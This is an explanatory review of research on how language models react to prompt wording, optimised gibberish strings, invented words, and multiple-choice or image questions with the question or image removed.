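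The scores also seem to come from very few prompts. All four of GPT-4o-mini's scores in the familiar area are multiples of one eighth, and Llama's are multiples of one sixth. With eight prompts, a single answer would change the score by 12.5 percentage points.

GPT-4o-mini was asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a tweet whose writer was looking forward to some art and a computer game. It answered "positive", which was the tweet's actual sentiment, so it had responded to the usual question instead of the one in the prompt. This error is more telling than a correct answer to a random-word instruction, since someone who sees a tweet and a list of sentiments can often guess what to do.

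The profiles are also hard to apply to the results on E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. Llama-4-Maverick's scores hardly changed between the two areas, which Shaib and colleagues read as a sign of memorised examples. But the model scored 0.72 to 0.84 on synonyms and paraphrases and 0.53 to 0.60 on antonyms and random words, as a model that understood the task might. None of the profiles accounts for GPT-4o's scores in the familiar area, which were 0.89 on both antonyms and random words but only 0.44 on synonyms.

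Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on it. Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models. They found that sentence patterns learned in training can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

### Instructions for the wrong task

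If a model can infer the task from the rest of the prompt, the instruction may matter little. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this with natural language inference, placing more than 30 instructions around the premise and hypothesis. Some described the task correctly ("Are we justified in saying that..."). Others described a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news, or made an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes for stock.

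The models received up to 256 labelled examples. Every model, from the smallest with 235 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, learned just as fast with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. Misleading instructions gave mixed results. Without an instruction, the models usually learned much more slowly, so they did not simply ignore the extra text.

Models can learn the task from labelled examples alone, so results without examples better show how much the instruction matters. Without examples, most models did little better than chance, but T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with "Is that grammatically correct?". All the sentences were grammatical, so a model judging grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% with a complaint about the inflections of Middle English.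 Webson and Pavlick find it hard to imagine a person doing this, though a person who saw two related sentences and had to answer yes or no might guess the task.

T0++ is also the main exception to their conclusion. Without examples, it was the only model that did better on average with proper instructions than with each of the other kinds. It had trained on more datasets than the other versions of T0, which suggests that varied training can make a model more responsive to instructions.

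The choice of answer words mattered more than the instruction. After 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of an ALBERT model by 22.2 percentage points. A smaller T0 model learned much faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" for entailment and "dog" for no entailment. A person who understood the instruction would need only a few examples to learn what "cat" and "dog" stood for. The models responded to the meaning of some words in the prompt, but not reliably to the sentence that described the task. They did reasonably well on HANS, so they weren't relying on word overlap alone.

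Batorski and colleagues built directly on this work by searching for instructions that were readable but irrelevant. They also tried prompts made mostly of meaningless strings. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55% with the gibberish prompts, 54% with the readable irrelevant prompts and 41% with the best of the standard prompts. The gibberish prompts included a little English to specify the answer format, which may account for some of the benefit.

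Models don't ignore the content of these prompts, since the results depend on which ones are used. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on school mathematics with prompts found for that benchmark, but 14% with prompts found for medical questions. The larger Qwen model also responded much more to plain commands than the 0.8-billion-parameter version. When told always to pick a prime number, it did so 66% of the time, compared with 13% for the smaller model. With irrelevant prompts designed to have the same effect, both models picked primes only about 15% of the time. So a model that ignores an instruction in one test doesn't necessarily ignore instructions in general.

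### Patterns in real training data

These links also arise by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied post-training, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If a dataset uses an unusual style, the model may learn to connect that style with the behaviour.

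The public training data for Tülu 3 include about 250 examples that reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to reject such claims, but it also rejected true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To test whether the examples were responsible, the researchers trained further models on altered data. Removing the rejection examples, or adding similar questions about true inventions with correct answers, made the models reject true claims less often. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. This is stronger evidence than the tests on existing models above, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed.

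Format can have a similar effect. When Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, changed little.

The researchers also found errors in leading models of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers had searched for such failures, so their results don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use. But rewording the prompts reduced the failures only slightly, so the cause was usually broader than one exact phrase. Without access to the training data, the researchers couldn't trace these errors to particular training examples.

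*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on questions whose form suggests the wrong approach. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers gave 30 such pairs to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave each of 100 people some of the same questions.

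| | Real riddles | Altered riddles with a plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered questions than on real riddles, though the drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered questions, the models answered as if there were a trick. None of them used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped them reach the plain answer.

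Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the form of a riddle is enough to trigger the search for a trick, but their memorisation check suggests that the models may instead have recalled the answers to particular riddles. Given the first 40% of each real riddle, some models could recite the rest almost word for word, much as Qwen did with contaminated mathematics problems. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they got its altered version wrong. Testing the models on new riddle-style questions that are not based on famous riddles would distinguish between the two explanations.

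## Can text that looks meaningless to people carry information for a model?

Language models can answer questions about passages that look like gibberish to people, and strings that work on one model often work on others. But most of these strings still contain recognisable words, and researchers found them by searching for text that a model could use. They are therefore weak evidence about whether arbitrary nonsense carries information.

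### Predictive patterns that people overlook

The argument comes from work on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a model labels them differently. They argued that these changes add real evidence for the new label. Images, they said, contain "non-robust features", which predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people.

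To test whether the alterations that fool a network are arbitrary, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a network gave them a different label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the new labels. A picture that a person would call a dog might now have the label "cat". If the alterations were arbitrary, the new network should have learned nothing useful about cats. Yet networks trained only on such pictures did well on new, unaltered ones, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

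The alterations therefore carried information about the labels, but not necessarily about cats and dogs. An artefact of the dataset would produce the same result if the new pictures came from the same source. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with meaningful ones. Others respond to artefacts unrelated to the object.

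People may also be better at seeing these patterns than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial picture. They did well above chance for most of the pictures.

### How a program finds a usable string

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make a similar argument about text. They use "unnatural language" for strings that look incomprehensible to people but still have a meaning for language models. To find one, they start with an ordinary sentence and search for a garbled version that models can translate back:

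1. Shuffle the words of the sentence and insert exclamation marks at random.
2. For each position, use the gradient to list the tokens most likely to make the translation succeed.
3. Make many candidates, each with one token replaced by a token from the list.
4. Score every candidate, keep the best one, and return to step 2.

The score of a candidate x is the total log probability that the models give to the original sentence S when they translate x:

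$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{M} \log P_M(S \mid x)$$

The sum covers the two models used in the search, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Suppose that, given one candidate string, one model assigns the original sentence a probability of 0.2 and the other assigns it 0.1. The candidate's score is −1.6 − 2.3 = −3.9. A candidate with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 scores −0.7 − 4.6 = −5.3, so the program chooses the first string, which both models can translate fairly well. This makes the chosen string more likely to work on a third model.

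The results are hard to read but partly intelligible. One original sentence was "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". Its garbled version contains "EcoGardenslaz", "sust", "able", "nouvelles", "packstoff" and "initiative" among stray symbols and word fragments. "Nouvelles" is French for "new", and "Packstoff" is German for packaging material. A reader asked which company launched the initiative could probably pick out the name, so texts like this may not be meaningless for the task.

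### Answering questions about garbled passages

Duan and colleagues garbled two kinds of passage and left the questions about them in plain English. The factual passages described invented companies and people, so that a model couldn't have learned the answers in training. The arithmetic passages came from 100 easy school problems. In the table, "shuffled" passages are the ones the search started from, with the words out of order and exclamation marks added. The search did not use any of the five models in the table.

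| Model | Facts, original | Facts, shuffled | Facts, optimised | Arithmetic, original | Arithmetic, shuffled | Arithmetic, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
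| Average | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The optimised passages did better than the shuffled ones on every model, so the search added something that several models could use. A model doesn't need chat training to use these passages. The base version of Llama-3-8B, given eight solved examples in ordinary English, answered 42% of the optimised arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 87% of the originals.

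The factual questions are an easy test, because a model can often answer by finding a name in the passage. Shuffled text was enough to answer about half of them. Arithmetic questions are harder to answer this way, and the optimised passages reduced accuracy on them by more than a third.

Duan and colleagues explain the results by proposing that models first filter out the noise, then work out how the remaining keywords belong together. To support the first step, they delete one token at a time and measure how much the model's last layer changes. Deleting a token from the original sentence usually caused a larger change than deleting an added one. But filtering can't explain why optimised passages work better than shuffled ones, since the shuffled passages contain all the original words and the only noise in them is exclamation marks. The search must have improved the order of the words or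 added tokens that help to connect them.

The evidence for the second step is weaker. In a few examples, the researchers converted a model's internal states back into words. The garbled text contained "sold Brandon He", and the resulting words included "He sold". They also found that the internal states for the garbled and original passages became more alike as the model read the question, but that would tend to happen anyway because both inputs end with the same question.

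The researchers also tried to show that the optimised passages do more than preserve keywords. They kept the most influential 70% of the tokens in each arithmetic passage, in their original order, and deleted the rest. Accuracy on four models was only 12% to 25% with these shortened passages, against 41% to 75% with the optimised ones. But the deletions could remove numbers needed for the answer. In one problem, Carly collects seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The shortened version lost the 14, which made the total impossible to work out, while the optimised version kept all three numbers.

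The most important limit on these results is that the search keeps only strings from which models can recover the original text, so it would be surprising if those strings carried no information. When Duan and colleagues tried to ban the original words from the strings, the results were much worse. Their experiments therefore show that models can recover the original text despite a great deal of clutter around words that people also know, but they don't reveal a language made of symbols without human meaning.

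### Learning from unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn from such strings. They took an instruction-tuning dataset of 1,000 examples and replaced each instruction with an optimised string, but left the answers readable. When GPT-4o compared the resulting models' replies with those of models trained on the original instructions, it chose the replies from the models trained on optimised strings between 47% and 52% of the time.

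A model can learn a lot about how an assistant writes from the answers alone, so this result may not show that the strings work as well as English. To check, the researchers trained more models with random tokens as instructions, or with no instructions. The table gives the average scores on MixEval, a mixture of question-answering tests.

| Base model | Original instructions | Optimised strings | No instructions | Random tokens |
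|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.627 |

The two smaller models achieved most of their score even when trained without instructions. On the multiple-choice part of the test, Llama-3-8B even did better after training without instructions (0.579) than with the original ones (0.545). The fair measure of an instruction's value is therefore the gain over having none. For Llama-3-70B, the original instructions added 12.9 percentage points and the optimised strings added 11.7, so the strings kept most of the benefit.

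The experiment did not include a control model trained on shuffled instructions. The optimised strings contain many of the original words, and the same words in shuffled order might have produced much of the gain. So the experiment shows that the strings contain useful information, but not that the search created it.

In another test, training on optimised arithmetic problems raised average accuracy on new optimised problems to 32%, compared with 21% after training on ordinary ones. The strings must therefore have regularities that a model can learn, even if these are only kinds of clutter it can safely ignore.

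### The anatomy of an optimised prompt

Other researchers use nearly the same search to find any string that makes a model produce a particular output, whether or not the string preserves the meaning of an ordinary prompt. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, had Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, continue passages from Wikipedia. They then searched for ten-token strings that led the model to write exactly the same continuation, and collected 208 successful cases.

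One of these strings contains "autoimmune", "antibodies" and several fragments, and ends with "they". The model continued with "attack the body's own tissues". The string's topic is clear even though it isn't a sentence, and "they" makes a verb such as "attack" a natural next word.

To find out what each token does, the researchers first deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73.2% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average. Next they replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training data. Four kinds of token emerged:

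| Kind of token | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Nearly always changes the continuation | Nearly always changes the continuation |
| Keyword | Changes the continuation | Only a few, usually related, tokens work, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" |
| Filler | Changes the continuation | Many unrelated tokens work |
| Removable token | None | Not tested |

The text looks odd partly because the program must fill all ten positions, even if six or seven tokens would be enough. Digits, punctuation, pieces of code and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens, but only 24.1% of those that remained.

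The last token matters so much because the model has to continue directly from it. Most neighbouring tokens inside the optimised strings never appear side by side in the training data. But the last token and the first word of the continuation appear side by side there about as often as neighbouring words in ordinary text do.

Some replacements changed the output in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the model wrote "the largest city in Canada" instead of "the largest city in Arizona". The model evidently used the meaning of the city's name, even though the text around it was gibberish.

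The researchers also marked which tokens looked important to them. Those tokens had a median of two workable replacements, compared with 15 for the others. The researchers had seen the continuation before judging, so this shows that people can make sense of the strings afterwards, but not that they could predict what a string would do.

Token order matters too, along with keywords and a suitable last token. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the overlap with the original continuation fell to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or to 0.06 if they kept the last token in place. One reason may be that shuffling separates pieces of the same word. The measure is also strict, since a continuation on the same subject in different words would score badly.

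The same treatment had similar effects on ordinary text. The researchers could shorten more than 99.5% of the original Wikipedia prompts without changing the continuation, removing 61% of the tokens on average. Shuffling the remaining tokens ruined those prompts as well. This is good evidence that optimised strings exploit the way a model normally continues text, much as input reduction shows how few words a classifier needs. However, the researchers could shorten 86% of the optimised strings for Pythia-12B but only 27% of those for OLMo-7B-Instruct.

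### A few cues and a lot of stored knowledge

An optimised string can be short because the model has already learned most of what it will write. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token strings that made LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models write a chosen sentence. One target was "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." The string that produced it contains "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota", which narrow down the subject.

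Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although these words never appeared in the targets. Strings for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The model had presumably learned what kind of text follows such words, so the words could steer it towards the right style before other cues determined the topic. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens in a string also appeared in the target sentence.

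The search works best for text to which the model already assigns a high probability. With Vicuna-7B, it succeeded for 66% of Wikipedia sentences, 40% of news headlines and 35% of sentences from company emails, but for less than 3% of random series of tokens. This suggests that the strings don't carry all the information themselves. If they did, the search should work about equally well for any target of the same length.

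These strings are also fragile. Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of them from working, and removing the punctuation stopped 97%. When Cherepanova and Zou gave the models random tokens, the typical reply was that the question made no sense. So, for these chat models at least, not every piece of gibberish carries a hidden meaning.

In a larger comparison, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model trained on children's stories. They deleted one token at a time from each prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. Here too, punctuation was often the most influential token, and nouns were the most common kind of word overall. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern. For the story model, deleting the full stop at the end of a list beginning "Bee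 Squeak Dickie paw" had about six times the effect of deleting the next most influential token.

Optimised prompts relied more on tokens that were rare in the training data, some of which may have had too little training to behave normally. A simple classifier could also distinguish optimised prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy, using a small part of a model's internal activity.

In the instruction-tuned models, an optimised prompt and its ordinary counterpart looked similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and became similar again only near the end. This suggests that the model doesn't simply translate the garbled prompt into ordinary English and then process it as usual. The result doesn't refute Duan and colleagues, because they searched for strings that models could translate, while these prompts only had to produce similar outputs.

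### Do the strings work on other models?

A string that exploits an accident of one model's training should fail on others. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues tested this with garbled versions of ordinary requests in *Prompts have evil twins* (2024). Their program sampled 100 replies to a request, then searched for a different prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. The resulting "evil twin" of "Describe the star formation process" included "Produ", "cation of stars" and "efect".

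They measured how closely a new prompt p matches the original p* by averaging over replies d to the original:

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

A value of zero means that the two prompts produce the same replies with the same probabilities. The garbled prompt about stars scored 4.4, while a readable guess by GPT-4, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. A typical reply was therefore about 80 times less likely after the garbled prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after the readable one. These ratios are large partly because small differences multiply over the many tokens in a reply. The measure also depends on the exact wording of replies, so the garbled prompt's lower score doesn't mean that the model understood it better.

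The researchers then gave 100 garbled prompts found with Vicuna-7B to 14 models, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the original request. Vicuna-7B itself got the top mark for 71 prompts, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36.

The strings contain something that many models can use, but people may be able to notice it too. The most successful searches started from GPT-4's readable guess, and their results still contained words such as "stars" or "aerate soil". These results beat the guess itself in 92% of comparisons, compared with only 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the strings that transferred best between models contained a larger share of English words, which there would be no reason to expect if models shared a code that people couldn't read.

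### Guessing what an invented word means

Invented words have no dictionary meaning, but they still carry information. They may resemble real words, and the surrounding sentence limits what they could mean.

A model receives an unfamiliar word as several familiar pieces. Melamed and colleagues mention that DALL-E 2, an image generator, drew birds in response to "Apoploe vesrreaitais". The philosopher Raphaël Millière suggested that the pieces resembled the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae. If so, the phrase is closer to a misspelling of those names than to a secret word for "bird".

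People make guesses of this kind too. Sabbatino, Troiano and colleagues (2022), in *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary*, asked 120 people to compare 272 invented words by how strongly they associated each one with six emotions. The ratings were fairly consistent. When the researchers split the judgements for each emotion in half, the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for real words.

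Some of the agreement came from invented words that resemble real ones. "Juy", which resembles "joy", got the highest score for joy, and "flike", which contains "like", was close behind. Sounds may have contributed as well. Words beginning with "sh", such as "shrizz", tended to score higher for surprise than for fear. But the researchers compared many sounds and emotions, so some of these patterns are probably due to chance.

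A small neural network predicted these ratings much less accurately. The best version learned from the spelling of real words and reached an average correlation of 0.17 on 68 invented words, or about 3% of the variation. The result shows that spelling gave this network a little usable information, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of large language models.

Some evidence suggests that language models also process unfamiliar words by their resemblance to known ones. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* describes a study in which people and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, chose between "-ness" and "-ity" to turn 200 invented adjectives into nouns. The researchers concluded that the model relied mainly on analogies with stored examples, much as people do, rather than on grammatical rules.

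### Sentences with most of the words missing

The sentence around an invented word can reveal more about the word than its spelling does. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in longer texts with random pronounceable strings, but kept the grammatical words, the word order and endings such as "-ed". They then asked language models to translate the result into normal English.

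One text was a sports report published on the day of the test, so the model could not have memorised it. It contained the phrase "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", which Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated as "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards". The model probably recognised American football from the numbers, which helped it translate the rest of the passage.

The translation was fluent but often wrong. It named the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins, and it turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth", which reverses the point. The model could recover the subject from the sentence structure and the numbers, but it filled in these details with plausible guesses.

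A single real word can make a large difference. In another test, the original text was a shopper's question about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 first produced a story about the flavouring MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", it wrote about a Dutch smoked beef, which was much closer to the original.

Models may also draw on memory. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced every content word in a short passage about American federal law with "BLANK", and Gemini 3 Pro still recovered most of the argument, including the name of the state, Massachusetts. Nothing in the blanked text pointed to Massachusetts, so that detail must have come from the model's training, perhaps from similar legal disputes or from the published passage itself. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think the model more likely reconstructed the passage than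 recalled it, because no model recovered the passage's example of hearing aid labels.

These examples show that a text without familiar content words can still contain clues that narrow down its meaning, and that people can sense some of this. A research assistant who read the legal passage with invented words said it reminded him of Hammurabi's code, an ancient collection of laws. Because the examples were selected, they don't measure how often models succeed.

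Models seem to process sentences made of invented words with many of the internal components that they use for English. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced every word in a set of English sentences with an invented one and looked for the components that affected the models' answers. These overlapped substantially with the components for English sentences, whereas little overlap would be expected if the components responded only to meaningful language.

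### Restoring scrambled text

Models can often restore damaged text when asked. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give the familiar example "if yuo cna raed tihs", which both people and language models can read. Each scrambled word still resembles one real word, and a reader can confirm the guess from the surrounding words.

Duan and colleagues tested restoration on their optimised passages. The translations matched the originals exactly for 56% of the factual passages and 66% of the arithmetic ones, and many of the others were close. The search had selected passages that were easy to translate back, which raised these figures, so they don't show how well a model would restore a randomly shuffled sentence.

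A model that can restore a text doesn't necessarily do so before answering. Mistral-7B, one of the models used in the search, solved 85% of the original arithmetic problems but only 42% of the optimised versions. If it can restore about two-thirds of the passages exactly, it should have solved more than half of the problems by restoring each passage first. Models can also explain text they can't restore, as in the earlier tests with scrambled expressions that they couldn't put back in order. To find out whether a correct answer depended on restoration, researchers would need to compare the model's answer with its restoration for each passage, using passages that weren't selected for being recoverable.

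## When a model answers without the question, is it guessing from cues or inferring what is missing?

A model can do either, and its answer alone seldom shows which. In an example from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a model sees only the four options of a multiple-choice question: soda can, styrofoam plate, motor oil and medicine. It may pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which exploits a flaw in the question. Or it may notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question was about recycling, and pick the soda can for the intended reason, which takes some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

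### Four options and no question

The test resembles the hypothesis-only baselines for natural language inference, except that researchers don't train a new model. They show an existing model a few solved examples, each with four options and the letter of the right one but no question, and then give it new options to choose from. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open models, including LLaMA-2 and Mixtral, on ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer would. LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

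HellaSwag may be especially easy because people wrote the right answers and a program wrote the wrong ones, so style could reveal the answer. Mixtral and the small model Phi-2 did better on it when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four. On ARC and MMLU, judging the options separately worked less well, so the models must have gained something from comparing them. Guessing from cues and inferring the missing question can both require such a comparison.

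To test inference directly, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing straight from the options. When the researchers replaced the model's question with a random one from the test set, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, so the models did use the questions they had written. But writing a question first and choosing straight from the options often succeeded on different items. Agreement between the two methods averaged 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so inferring the question probably explains only some of the models' success when the question is missing.

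The researchers also checked a sample of LLaMA-2's invented questions on ARC by hand. When the model's final answer was right, 42% of the answerable questions had the same meaning as the original. When it was wrong, none did. Answerable questions with a different meaning helped little in finding the right answer, since a person who answered them would have scored 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

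### What reasoning models write

Reasoning models write out their working, which gives researchers more to examine. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They took 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level test. In the prompt, they told the model that the question was missing and that it should use any strategy necessary.

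All 12 models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the models were given the question. Setting GPT-5 Mini to reason for longer made little difference. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 48.5%, so it still usually guessed.

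The written working, or trace, is useful evidence only if it reflects how the model chose. The researchers made three checks:

1. They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. Most models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict, so writing the trace had not replaced their usual behaviour with something else.
2. They gave the traces to GPT-5 and asked which option the model had picked. It was right more than 90% of the time.
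3. They altered the options of 42 ARC questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The three models tested always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

These checks rule out traces unrelated to the answer, but not the possibility that a model settles on an option early and then writes a plausible case for it. Such a trace would also support the answer and could also mention a banana. The researchers therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence".

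One researcher then read 180 traces from ARC, some correct and some incorrect, and sorted them by strategy. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them and agreed with the first in 93% of cases.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact | Choosing "need energy to survive" as a universal truth |
| Rule out false options | Rejecting a food chain in which rabbits eat mice |
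| Find a pattern | Noting that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Infer the question | Guessing that it asks how to get reliable results |
| Use a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

The use of shallow cues is the only clear sign of a faulty question. On ARC, shallow cues were also more common in traces that led to a wrong answer. When the model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures on ARC, and in 77% and 13% on MMLU.

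### Which came first, the question or the answer?

The gap between 83% and 9% could appear even if the model chose its answer first and wrote the question afterwards, so it is not strong evidence that inferring the question produces the right answer. Suppose a model picks the soda can because it is the only drink, then writes a question that "soda can" would answer. Recycling is an obvious topic, so its question matches the original. If it had picked motor oil, it would have written a question about motor oil, which could not match. A correct pick therefore makes a matching question more likely, even if the question played no part in the choice.

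One published trace shows how hard it is to tell guessing from cues apart from inferring the missing question, because the model appears to do both. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, it first looked for the odd one out and found two candidates, trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It then chose trees because "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" seemed a more likely exam question.

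The researchers' own statistics are also a reason not to give inference too much credit. Traces in which the model tried to infer the question were no more likely to end in a right answer than other traces, on either ARC or MMLU. Inference may still have helped on particular items, since a model might turn to it when the options offer no easier way to choose.

Editing the options is a more direct test because it changes what the model can use. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, as the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle, so it had clearly relied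 on the odd one out. This is only one case, but making the same edit to hundreds of questions would show how often the model relies on such cues.

### Could the model remember the question?

Benchmark contamination is another possible explanation. A model may recognise a set of options from ARC or MMLU and recall the question that went with them, which would look like skilful inference. Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule this out. None of the inferred questions repeated the original word for word, but a model can remember the content of a question without its wording.

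The 2024 study looked for memorised answers by showing the question with the right answer in all four positions. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and none did much better than the baseline. But a model could score poorly on this test and still have memorised which question belongs to which options. As with the mathematics problems, a better test would use questions written after the model's training.

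### A rule for flagging faulty questions

BenchMarker is a set of tools for finding faults in multiple-choice benchmarks. It flags a question as having a shortcut if two conditions hold:

1. Models can pick the right answer from the options alone.
2. The question they infer does not match the original.

Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) each give an answer and guess the missing question, and the program takes a majority vote. Another model judges whether the questions match. On 271 human-labelled examples, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 82% of the time. Labelling every question as sound would have agreed 64% of the time.

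The second condition makes a large difference. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but Balepur and colleagues flagged only 6%. They flagged 12% of MMLU and 31% of HellaSwag.

The rule can wrongly clear a question or wrongly flag one. It clears a question if the model picks the only drink and then thinks of recycling, which is a real risk because the models answer before they guess the question. It also flags a question that a model answered by recognising the only true statement among four, which takes knowledge rather than a trick. The 6% is therefore an estimate of how many questions have shortcuts, and the 83% is only an upper limit on how many could.

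Changing the scoring would not solve the problem either. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) suggest borrowing methods from school exams, such as deducting points for wrong answers. With four options, a penalty of a third of a point makes random guessing score zero on average. But GPT-5's guesses are well informed. It got 55.7% right on ARC without seeing the questions, so it would still average 0.557 − 0.443/3, or about 0.41 points per question.

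### Questions about an image that isn't there

In a similar test, researchers ask vision-language models, which take images as well as text, about an image but leave the image out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models of late 2025 described details of the missing images, without any sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. On six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

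Part of the accuracy a model keeps when its input is removed is luck. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, which is 71% of its score with images. Random guessing would score 20%, about a third of that score.

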